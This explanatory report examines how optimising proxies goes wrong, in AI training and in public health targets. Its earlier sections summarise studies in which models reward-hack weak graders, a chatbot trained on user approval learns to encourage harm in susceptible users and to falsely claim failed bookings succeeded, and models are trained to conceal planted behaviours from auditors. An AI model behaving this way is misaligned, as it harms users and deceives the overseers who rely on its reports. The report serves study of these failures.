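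Many of the weak grader's mistakes were ones a hurried inspector might make. When a criterion asked for two things, the grader often accepted one, and it gave credit for points an answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) likewise found graders giving credit for required content that was entirely absent, while the training reward rose and a panel's scores fell.

A stronger grader did not fully solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside judges to compare answers using the rubric, the judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something,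 and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is far easier than listing every way it could mislead. These results fit the theory of omitted attributes, although the researchers did not vary the rubrics to test the cause.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the turning point in a medical model. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Like most developers, the researchers chose the weaker grader because of cost; the stronger one was 20 times as expensive, which was affordable for occasional checks but not for every answer. They reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raised the score. Ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's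 average score in the later part of training from 28.2% to 30.1% but hardly changed the peak.

In both medical studies, the final judges were language models, not doctors. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not make one score fall while the other rises, but they accept that a judge whose errors change along with the answers could. This objection applies less to *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal questions that measured accuracy. Training changed 141 of 320 test answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer, cited more sources and used more legal language, so readers who judged them by how professional they sounded would have seen an improvement.

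These experiments show that optimising a proxy can worsen results on the goal it stands for. They cannot show how often this happens in public services, because the researchers chose the proxies, the graders and the length of training. Many tools that rank patients or screen benefit claims are much simpler than language models. A fixed formula for predicting cost, or a written rule about eligibility, does not search for new ways to raise its score. If its proxy stops tracking the goal, the more likely cause is that staff, suppliers or patients have changed their behaviour in response to it. The closest public-sector equivalent to these experiments would be a system that its operator repeatedly retrains on the results it produces.

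### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, such as a thumbs-up. These ratings are free and measure satisfaction directly, but users may approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a second language model to play the users.

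In their therapy-style setting, simulated users described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and said they strongly wanted to give in. The users then rated the chatbot's reply, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings, repeating the cycle several times. The original chatbot had ordinary safety training and almost never encouraged users to give in. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds.

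Because real users differ, the researchers also tested a mixed population in which most users approved of sound advice and as few as 2% approved of encouragement to do harm. The chatbot learned to use the background details it received about each user to distinguish the two groups. It encouraged the susceptible minority to do harm and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The background details often implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot still treated the two groups differently when the researchers removed this hint.

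The developer of such a system would have had little warning of the harm. User satisfaction went up, and 98% of users received good advice. The chatbot trained with a user group that was 2% susceptible also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In the terms used earlier, the harm was an unnoticed consequence of an objective that nobody had designed to exploit anyone.

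Two safeguards worked poorly:

- The researchers mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting did not fall by much. The chatbot did score better on the standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it had a side effect in a separate setting, where the chatbot booked travel and its booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

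The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated, including the susceptible ones. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that the share need not be large, and they found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A later study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested a related kind of training, for warmth instead of user ratings. This training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Outside the laboratory, *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. It also cites reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's increasingly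 delusional account of events. These reports show that flattery can reach real users in distress, but they cannot establish how much harm it caused because they have no comparison group.

People who notice the flattery disagree about its cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users described it as a by-product of training, while many thought the company had chosen it to keep people engaged. Some stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Users cannot tell from the answers alone which explanation is right, because the flattery would look the same either way.

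### Searching for a planted aim

A dedicated investigation might find a harmful aim that ordinary tests miss. Researchers can measure how well such investigations work by planting the aim themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a particular country. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

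The investigator, also an AI system, questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
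| Conversation, plus many prompts that force the opening words of an answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The two most successful methods, having the model continue raw text or write the user's message, take it out of the assistant role in which it had learned to conceal the behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had used both in 2025 to audit a model trained to have a hidden objective. Forcing the opening words of a reply leaves the model in its assistant role, but can start it on an answer it would otherwise avoid. In AuditBench, all three methods improved on conversation alone only when a separate program generated a wide variety of prompts, and not when the investigator had to write its own.

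On average, five tools that gave access to a model's internal workings raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training in concealment. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned it from example conversations. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With raw-text prompts, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on written descriptions. The benefit of these prompts largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger concealment training. A chatbot that picks up a habit from users' ratings also learns from conversations, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how it would behave.

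Even these results overstate the investigator's ability, because it knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed to be wrong nine times out of ten. A patient or journalist examining a real chatbot would not know whether there was anything to find, and could usually rely only on ordinary conversation. In AuditBench, the investigator identified the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64 attempts when limited to ordinary conversation.

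## What performance targets did to health and public services

Hospitals and public agencies worked towards numerical targets long before anyone trained a language model on a reward. Most of these targets were public, and in a few cases researchers measured patient outcomes as well as the targeted figure.

### England's four-hour emergency target

The National Health Service (NHS) in England measures the share of people its accident and emergency departments (A&Es) admit, transfer or send home within four hours of arrival. From December 2004 the government required 98%, and in November 2010 it lowered the standard to 95%. Any wait over four hours counts as one failure, whether it exceeds the limit by five minutes or lasts all night.

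Managers had strong reasons to comply. In the early 2000s, the government gave each health organisation a yearly star rating, and managers with poor figures risked public shaming or dismissal. Fines came later. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that in 2011–12 a hospital paid about $300, roughly twice its average income from an emergency visit, for each late patient in any week it missed the target. Hospitals installed software that alerted doctors as a patient approached the limit.

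The reported figures improved quickly. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites national auditors who found that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E in 2002, but only 5.3% did between April and June 2004, although more people were attending. The auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied. Waits for planned treatment fell too. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

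Patients reported a smaller improvement. In 2004–05, 96% of patients were seen within four hours according to official figures, but in a national survey only 77% said they had been. This gap makes the official figure hard to accept without an independent check, though it does not prove that hospitals falsified their records, because patients may misjudge or misremember a long wait. Bevan and Hood found that nobody was checking systematically. The organisations being assessed supplied much of the data, and central government had little to gain from discovering that its successes were exaggerated.

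Evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries, surveys and anecdotes. The number of patients leaving A&E peaked at the four-hour limit. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to find each admitted patient a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

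The clearest harm came from a waiting-time target for new eye appointments. One major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher.

### Whether the four-hour target saved lives

A target can be gamed in this way and still benefit patients greatly. To find out whether this one did, Gruber and colleagues used the peak at four hours, because they had no records from before the target and no exempt hospitals for comparison.

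They first plotted how many patients left A&E at each point after arrival, and found a large excess just before the 240-minute limit and a shortage just after. They then used patients who left before 180 minutes or after 400 to estimate a smooth curve showing when patients would have left without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened the average wait by 7 minutes overall, and by 21 minutes for patients who left between 180 and 400 minutes. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner on average.

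Comparing deaths is harder, because the patients whom doctors hurried through might already have been healthier. The economists assumed that, among patients who would have waited more than four hours without the target, those whom doctors moved forward were similar to those who still waited that long. To test this, they compared characteristics that treatment cannot change. The two groups matched on age and arrival by ambulance, but the patients moved forward had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

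Among affected patients, the death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than it would otherwise have been. After a year, the reduction was about 3%. Total costs over the first 30 days rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only one year, each year of life gained cost about $43,000, just above the top of the British benchmark range and well below the usual American benchmark.

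The target also changed medical decisions in ways that look like gaming. Doctors ordered more tests, and patients were about 12% more likely to be admitted than expected. Hospitals received more money for the extra admissions, but procedures and time spent in hospital did not increase significantly, so many of these admissions seem to have been made to end the wait that the target measured.

Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, probably explain the fall in deaths. The target reduced waits and deaths by more among patients with more serious conditions, but it did not raise their admissions by more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the reduction in deaths hardly changed. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists acknowledged that these comparisons do not prove cause.

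The method also estimates only the effect of the deadline on patients close to it, with the hospital's staff and computer systems held constant, so it cannot measure the effect of the whole system of ratings and dismissals. It would overstate the time saved if doctors had neglected patients who normally leave early, but Gruber and colleagues found no sign of that. They did find that new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer when many others were approaching the limit. Even so, this is the strongest evidence on what the target did for patients, and it points to a substantial benefit. Quick decisions are often part of good emergency care, so hospitals trying to meet the target were also pursuing part of its purpose.

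### The four-hour target when hospitals cannot meet it

The NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the figure fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. In July 2026, NHS England (2026) reported that none of the 120 hospital organisations with major A&Es had reached 95%.

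Since 2023, national managers have set lower interim targets, most of which apply only to March. For March 2026, they offered a share of £80 million to hospitals that performed well or improved most. The national result was 77.1%, just short of the 78% target, and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) acknowledged a modest improvement. But after a similar scheme in March 2025, performance fell back in April, even though fewer people attended. Two decades earlier, Bevan and Hood had described hospitals responding in the same way, by bringing in extra staff for the measurement period.

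The share of patients who spend 12 hours or more in A&E rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025–26. The National Audit Office cites official statistics suggesting that these patients are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours, although differences in how ill they were may explain part of this. National managers set their first numerical limit on such waits in 2025, at 10% of attendances, and the NHS met it. Treating a patient who has waited 12 hours cannot improve the four-hour figure. In 2026, HSJ, a trade journal for NHS managers, reported that NHS England planned to concentrate on "near miss" breaches, among other groups, and that critics accused it of choosing easy improvements over the longest waits.

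However, bed shortages explain much of the problem, and A&E staff cannot solve them by changing their priorities. Hospitals filled 92% of their general beds on average in 2025–26, and many patients who were well enough to leave had nowhere suitable to go. NHS England collects no routine national data on how well patients move through the rest of the hospital. Since 2023 it has recorded the reasons for late discharge only for patients who have been in hospital for at least seven days.

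The national four-hour figure also depends on the mix of departments. In 2025–26, major A&Es dealt with 60.9% of patients within four hours, while minor-injury centres managed about 97%. Minor-injury centres now treat a larger share of patients than they did in 2011–12. If that share had stayed the same and each type of department performed as it does today, the national figure would be about 1.5 percentage points lower. The difference is small, and it may be sensible to treat a sprained ankle in a minor-injury centre.

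A change in recording can have a larger effect at a single hospital. In early 2026, NHS England's directors praised the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Essex for a 23% improvement in its four-hour performance. The hospital had climbed from 94th to 13th in the national league table within three quarters. But HSJ (2026) reported that a paper by a local health partnership attributed the early part of the climb mainly to a change in how the hospital recorded patients who received same-day emergency care. The paper found inconsistencies between two sets of the hospital's data and said the improvement "may not be real". These inconsistencies are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that anyone manipulated the figures.

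### Readmissions to American hospitals

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, normally pays a hospital for each admission. A hospital that sends patients home too early can earn a second payment when they come back. In 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program to change this incentive. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the maximum penalty rose to 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments.

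Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that readmissions for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, and that readmissions for conditions without penalties fell by less. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports a similar pattern across age groups. When the penalties began, readmissions for heart failure dropped by about 1.2 points among people aged 65 and over, and by about 0.7 points among people aged 40 to 64, most of whom do not have Medicare. Hospitals may have improved discharge for everyone, or something else may have reduced readmissions in both groups.

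Part of the fall came from hospitals recording more diagnoses, which the programme uses to adjust for how ill patients are. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 100 patients are readmitted, and the diagnoses recorded for all 100 imply that an average hospital would also have readmitted 20. If staff record more diagnoses for the same patients, the expected number might rise to 22. The hospital would then look 9% better than average, even though the same number of patients were readmitted.

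Around the time the programme was announced, new electronic standards allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses on each claim, which could make their results look better even if they did not intend it. Ody and colleagues estimated in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that accounting for this change reduced the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions by 48%. After they also corrected for hospitals' different starting points, the remaining fall was no larger for targeted conditions than in two comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system.

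The more serious dispute is about deaths. A hospital can reduce readmissions by caring for patients better after discharge, or by turning away people who need to come back. Wadhera and colleagues examined about eight million hospital stays in a 2018 study in *JAMA*. They measured how death rates changed after the penalties were announced and after they took effect, and compared these changes with the change between two earlier periods. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than the earlier trend for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away. When the researchers instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions.

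Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined whether mortality started rising more steeply when Medicare announced the programme or when the penalties began, as it should have if the programme had caused deaths. They found no such change at either point. On this reading, deaths after discharge were already rising for other reasons.

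Deaths in hospital complicate counts of deaths after discharge, because they affect which patients are counted. If a hospital keeps more very ill patients alive until discharge, more of them may die at home in the following month, even though its care has improved. *Error in Text* (2018), a correction to a commentary on Khera and colleagues' study, stated that for two of the three conditions, the long decline in hospital deaths slowed significantly after the announcement, then resumed at about the same rate once the penalties began. The commentary treated this as a question for further research.

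Outcomes also differed between groups of patients. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared death rates with those predicted from earlier trends. By the time of the penalties, the death rate after heart attacks was about 1.5 percentage points lower than predicted among Black patients and close to the prediction among White patients. Readmissions followed similar trends in both groups, so they cannot explain the difference in deaths.

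Neither harm nor a large benefit has therefore been proven. Both sides used national records covering millions of hospital stays. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the programme, which applied to almost every general hospital at once and so left no good comparison group.

### Payment for recorded illness in Medicare Advantage

About half of Medicare's members get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with age and recorded illness. The score is meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people. If the basic payment is $1,000 a month, a new diagnosis that raises a member's score from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the payment from $1,000 to $1,200, whether or not the member receives any more care.

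In traditional Medicare, doctors mostly earn fees for services and have less reason to record every condition. Comparing patients' scores in traditional Medicare and private plans would not isolate the effect of this difference, because the people who choose private plans might be healthier or sicker than those who don't. Geruso and Layton avoided this problem in *Upcoding* (2020) by studying whole counties. When people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, the total amount of illness in their county stays the same, so the county's average score would also stay the same if both kinds of insurance recorded illness in the same way. Instead, the average rose as the private share grew. They estimated that private plans gave their members scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

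Higher scores can be accurate, because some of the extra diagnoses are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare treated but did not record. An early diagnosis can also help a patient. The estimate measures a difference in recording and cannot distinguish thorough records from invented illness.

Medicare reduces all private plans' scores by 5.9% to allow for the difference. In March 2025, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that scores were about 10% too high even after that reduction, and that this would cost about $40 billion that year.

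Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses through chart reviews, in which they search medical records for conditions that doctors did not report on a claim. In a 2019 report, the inspector general of the US health department found that more than 99% of the chart reviews it examined added diagnoses rather than removing them, although an accurate search would find some errors in both directions. Diagnoses that appeared only in chart reviews, with no record of a related service, brought insurers an estimated $6.7 billion for 2017.

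Software that reads medical records makes such searches much cheaper. It could look for unsupported diagnoses as easily as missing ones, so what it finds depends largely on what its owner asks for. In May 2025, the agency that runs Medicare announced it would audit all eligible private plans every year and use technology to flag diagnoses that the records did not support. In January 2026, it proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers had not linked to a particular visit, starting with payments for 2027. That rule would remove one source of extra payment without anyone having to prove a diagnosis false.

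### Waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2011, it set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days of the date they wanted, and waiting times counted towards senior managers' performance ratings. In 2014, a retired doctor in Phoenix, Arizona, alleged that the local VA hospital kept secret waiting lists and that veterans had died while waiting.

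The department's inspector general compared the hospital's figures with the records of a sample of 226 veterans. Phoenix had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the veterans in the sample had waited 115 days on average. Investigators also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for such an appointment but whom staff had left off the official electronic list, so their waits were not counted.

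Staff also changed the date from which waits were counted. A scheduler would find the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, offer it to the veteran, and record that date as the one the veteran had wanted, so the computer showed a wait of zero days. Because every entry looked normal, a manager who checked only the system's totals could not have discovered the problem.

The inspector general's final report, in August 2014, identified 28 patients who had clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. The investigators could not conclusively establish that the delays had caused the deaths. Early news reports that 40 veterans had died because of the waiting lists went further than this evidence. The falsification was well established, and inspectors found similar scheduling practices at other VA sites. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs resigned in May 2014, and the department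 dropped the 14-day goal from managers' performance plans.

The Phoenix case comes closer to hidden optimisation than the others. The target was known inside the department, but staff hid the real waits from patients and from officials in Washington. A veteran could tell that his appointment was months away, but he could not know that the hospital was reporting the wait as zero days.

### Telephone waits at Social Security

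The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes the average time callers to its national number wait for an answer. During 2025, the agency routed more calls to an automated agent and reported that the average wait had fallen. Critics in Congress objected that the figure excluded time spent waiting for a callback.

An agency's reported average wait can depend heavily on how it defines waiting. Suppose that 100 callers each used to wait 30 minutes. An automated agent now answers 40 of them immediately, another 30 request a callback and receive it an hour later, and the last 30 still wait 30 minutes. If the agency counts the first two groups as waiting zero minutes, the average falls to 9 minutes. If it includes the hour before each callback, the average is 27.

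Neither figure measures whether callers got what they needed. If the automated agent solved all 40 problems, those callers are much better off, but if half of them had to ring again, the agency may count each repeat caller as two quick answers. Many people would also prefer a callback to an hour on hold, so the shorter average reflects some real convenience. To judge the change, an auditor would need to follow each caller across repeat calls until someone resolved their problem.

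### Telling improvement from its substitutes

Bevan and Hood pointed out that a ministry which knows only that a hospital has met its target cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured care has suffered, whether staff have met the target without serving its purpose, or whether the data are wrong. A slightly different division fits the cases here. It separates changing a category from inventing a record, because the two call for different remedies.

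| How the number improved | What happened | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The goal improved along with the number | An outcome outside the target, such as deaths |
| Shifted effort | Staff took time or money from work that did not count | Records of the neglected work, such as follow-up appointments |
| Relabelling | The same events moved into a more favourable category | The number recalculated under a fixed definition |
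| Falsification | Someone entered information they knew to be untrue | Independent records and interviews with staff |

The four-hour target produced real improvement, but some hospitals also relabelled trolleys as beds. The cancelled eye appointments were a case of shifted effort, as the multitask model predicts. The readmissions programme involved a good deal of relabelling and an uncertain amount of improvement. Medicare Advantage also involved a good deal of relabelling, where a diagnosis becomes falsification only if someone knows that the patient does not have the condition. In Phoenix, staff falsified the dates. The telephone figures could reflect both improvement and relabelling, but the average does not show how much of each.

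Relabelling is the hardest to judge, because every record may be true. A hospital may have good medical reasons to treat someone in a same-day unit, and an insurer may be right that a member has diabetes. The problem appears only when someone compares the new total with an old one, or with that of an organisation that records things differently.

An AI system rewarded when a case falls below a limit will have reason to concentrate on cases near the limit and neglect those far beyond it. Relabelling should also become more common where software makes it cheap, as in chart review, because a company no longer has to pay someone to read every record. A well-chosen target can still do a great deal of good. Faster decisions in A&E probably saved lives because waiting was itself dangerous. Before an agency gives a measure to an AI system, it is worth asking whether patients would be better off if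 that number improved and nothing else did.

The size of these effects does not carry over to AI systems, because it depended on particular fines, ratings and staff. English doctors went on treating patients with knife wounds immediately, regardless of the waiting-time target, and Gruber and colleagues took this professional restraint as one reason to trust their method. By default, a program has no such restraint. Phoenix also does not show that an AI system would falsify records. The schedulers there understood what the dates were supposed to mean, and many worked under managers whose ratings depended on them. A scheduling program could record the same false zero waits without understanding this, if its developers rewarded it for short recorded waits and let it fill in the date itself.

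## Audits of algorithms that allocate care

Hospitals and public agencies use algorithms to help decide who gets extra nursing, a donated organ or help at home. Outsiders can check an algorithm by comparing its scores with what later happened to the people it scored, but they seldom get the records they need. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access when they audited the American cost-based score. Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained the scores, the insurance claims behind them and the patients' later medical records. They also knew which outcome the developers had trained the model to predict.

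### Equal scores and unequal illness

The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year, the algorithm used a patient's age, sex and claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the coming year. It did not use race. Spending was the label, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

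At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements strengthen the finding because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how thoroughly doctors record them.

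The score predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The disparity arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggested several reasons, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and mistrust of doctors, but could not separate them with their data.

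An invented example with two patients shows how an accurate forecast can produce this result. Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Anna saw several specialists last year, and her care cost $12,000. Beth could not get time off work for most of her appointments, so hers cost $7,000. A simple model might use this formula:

Predicted cost = $2,000 + half of last year's cost + $500 for each recorded condition

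Anna's score is $10,000 and Beth's is $7,500. If the cut-off is $9,000, Anna gets a place, but Beth would need three more recorded conditions to qualify. If Beth still cannot get time off next year, her care will again cost less than Anna's, and the forecast will be right. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong.

To measure how much the disparity affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, which a hospital would not have known about when selecting patients, so the result is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would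 do.

### Changing the label

To see what a better label could achieve, the researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. They tested the models on patients whose records they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
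|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for 41% more of the chronic illness and 27% less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still have chosen the model that predicted cost, so the choice of what to predict depends on what the programme is for.

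Doctors made the final decision for many patients and could have corrected the original score, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic illness would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so this comparison does not measure the doctors' judgement alone.

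The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the disparity. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The researchers and the company planned to put the improvements into a later version of the product. The 84% figure comes from a test on existing data, so it is not evidence that any hospital changed its list. The audit did not name the product, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as ImpactPro, sold by the American company Optum. A reporter for Scientific American asked eight large insurers and two major hospitals about the findings for the article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health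 Care Risk Algorithm*, and all declined to comment. Similar tools may well have the same problem. A 2016 review by the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used ones by how well they predicted cost.

The use of cost as a label was known within the industry, but many patients did not know that hospitals used such algorithms. The racial disparity appears to have been an unnoticed consequence, and the audit offers no evidence that anyone concealed it. The audit also does not establish proxy drift, because it did not test whether the gap between cost and need was widening.

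### How the UK scores patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). The new scheme ranks adults across the country for livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the livers from deceased donors. For the rest, doctors at the nearest transplant centre still choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists its aims as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

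Most patients receive a Transplant Benefit Score, which is recalculated for each liver because it depends on the donor as well as the patient. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that it uses 28 facts about the two people. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would live with that liver, and another predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant. The score is the difference:

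Benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Both predictions count only the next five years, however, so any life beyond that adds nothing to the score. With invented figures, the limit can reverse the order of two patients:

| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
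| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without one | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Benefit counted by the score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Whole lifetime, with a transplant | 36 | 15 |
| Whole lifetime, without one | 6 | 3 |
| Lifetime benefit | 30 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 18 more years from it. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly every group can expect about 4.5 years of life within the five-year limit. This half of the calculation therefore differs little between patients, and the ranking depends mostly on how soon each would die without a transplant.

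A health service could reasonably choose to help the patients in most immediate danger, and the 60-year-old in the example is in more danger. But the main argument for replacing the old system was that the new scheme would measure benefit, and it mostly measures need instead.

### Warnings about the liver score

According to Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group pointed out the effect of the five-year limit through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. In November 2023, the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who had learned of the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it, nobody could override it, and she had no way to appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score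 high enough for priority, however ill they were. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* also found a severe bias against younger patients.

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different data, so nobody could see the problem by inspecting either model alone. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score during its first three years, and NHS Blood and Transplant revised the calculation in October 2022.

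The evidence that the scheme saved lives overall is less certain than its supporters suggest. Narayanan and colleagues criticise the score but write that follow-up studies confirmed it saved more lives than the old system. The official monitoring figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* are mixed. In the years after the change, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% in the years before. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

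Some of these years were better than any before the scheme, which is consistent with the scheme having saved lives. But the period includes the pandemic, and the country switched from regional to national sharing of livers the day it adopted the score. National sharing alone could have sent more livers to the patients in greatest danger, so comparing the years before and after cannot isolate the score's effect.

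NHS Blood and Transplant later began a formal review. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, helped gather views and explained that a scheme could favour the sickest patients, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain the most from one. In April 2025, patient charities issued a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, calling for independent experts to check the calculation and for the NHS to publish it in a form patients could follow.

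The review's draft recommendations, which the public could discuss in September 2025, went well beyond extending the five-year limit. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a chronic liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, describes proposals for:

- a simpler score based on need, including quality of life as well as the risk of death
- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted factor
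- a way for patients to appeal
- a tool that would let people calculate their own priority

PSC Support backed the proposals but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not reached patients. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 to January 2026, Derek Manas, the medical director for transplantation, announced that the committee had finished its review and that the work would move to implementation. He gave no date for a new score.

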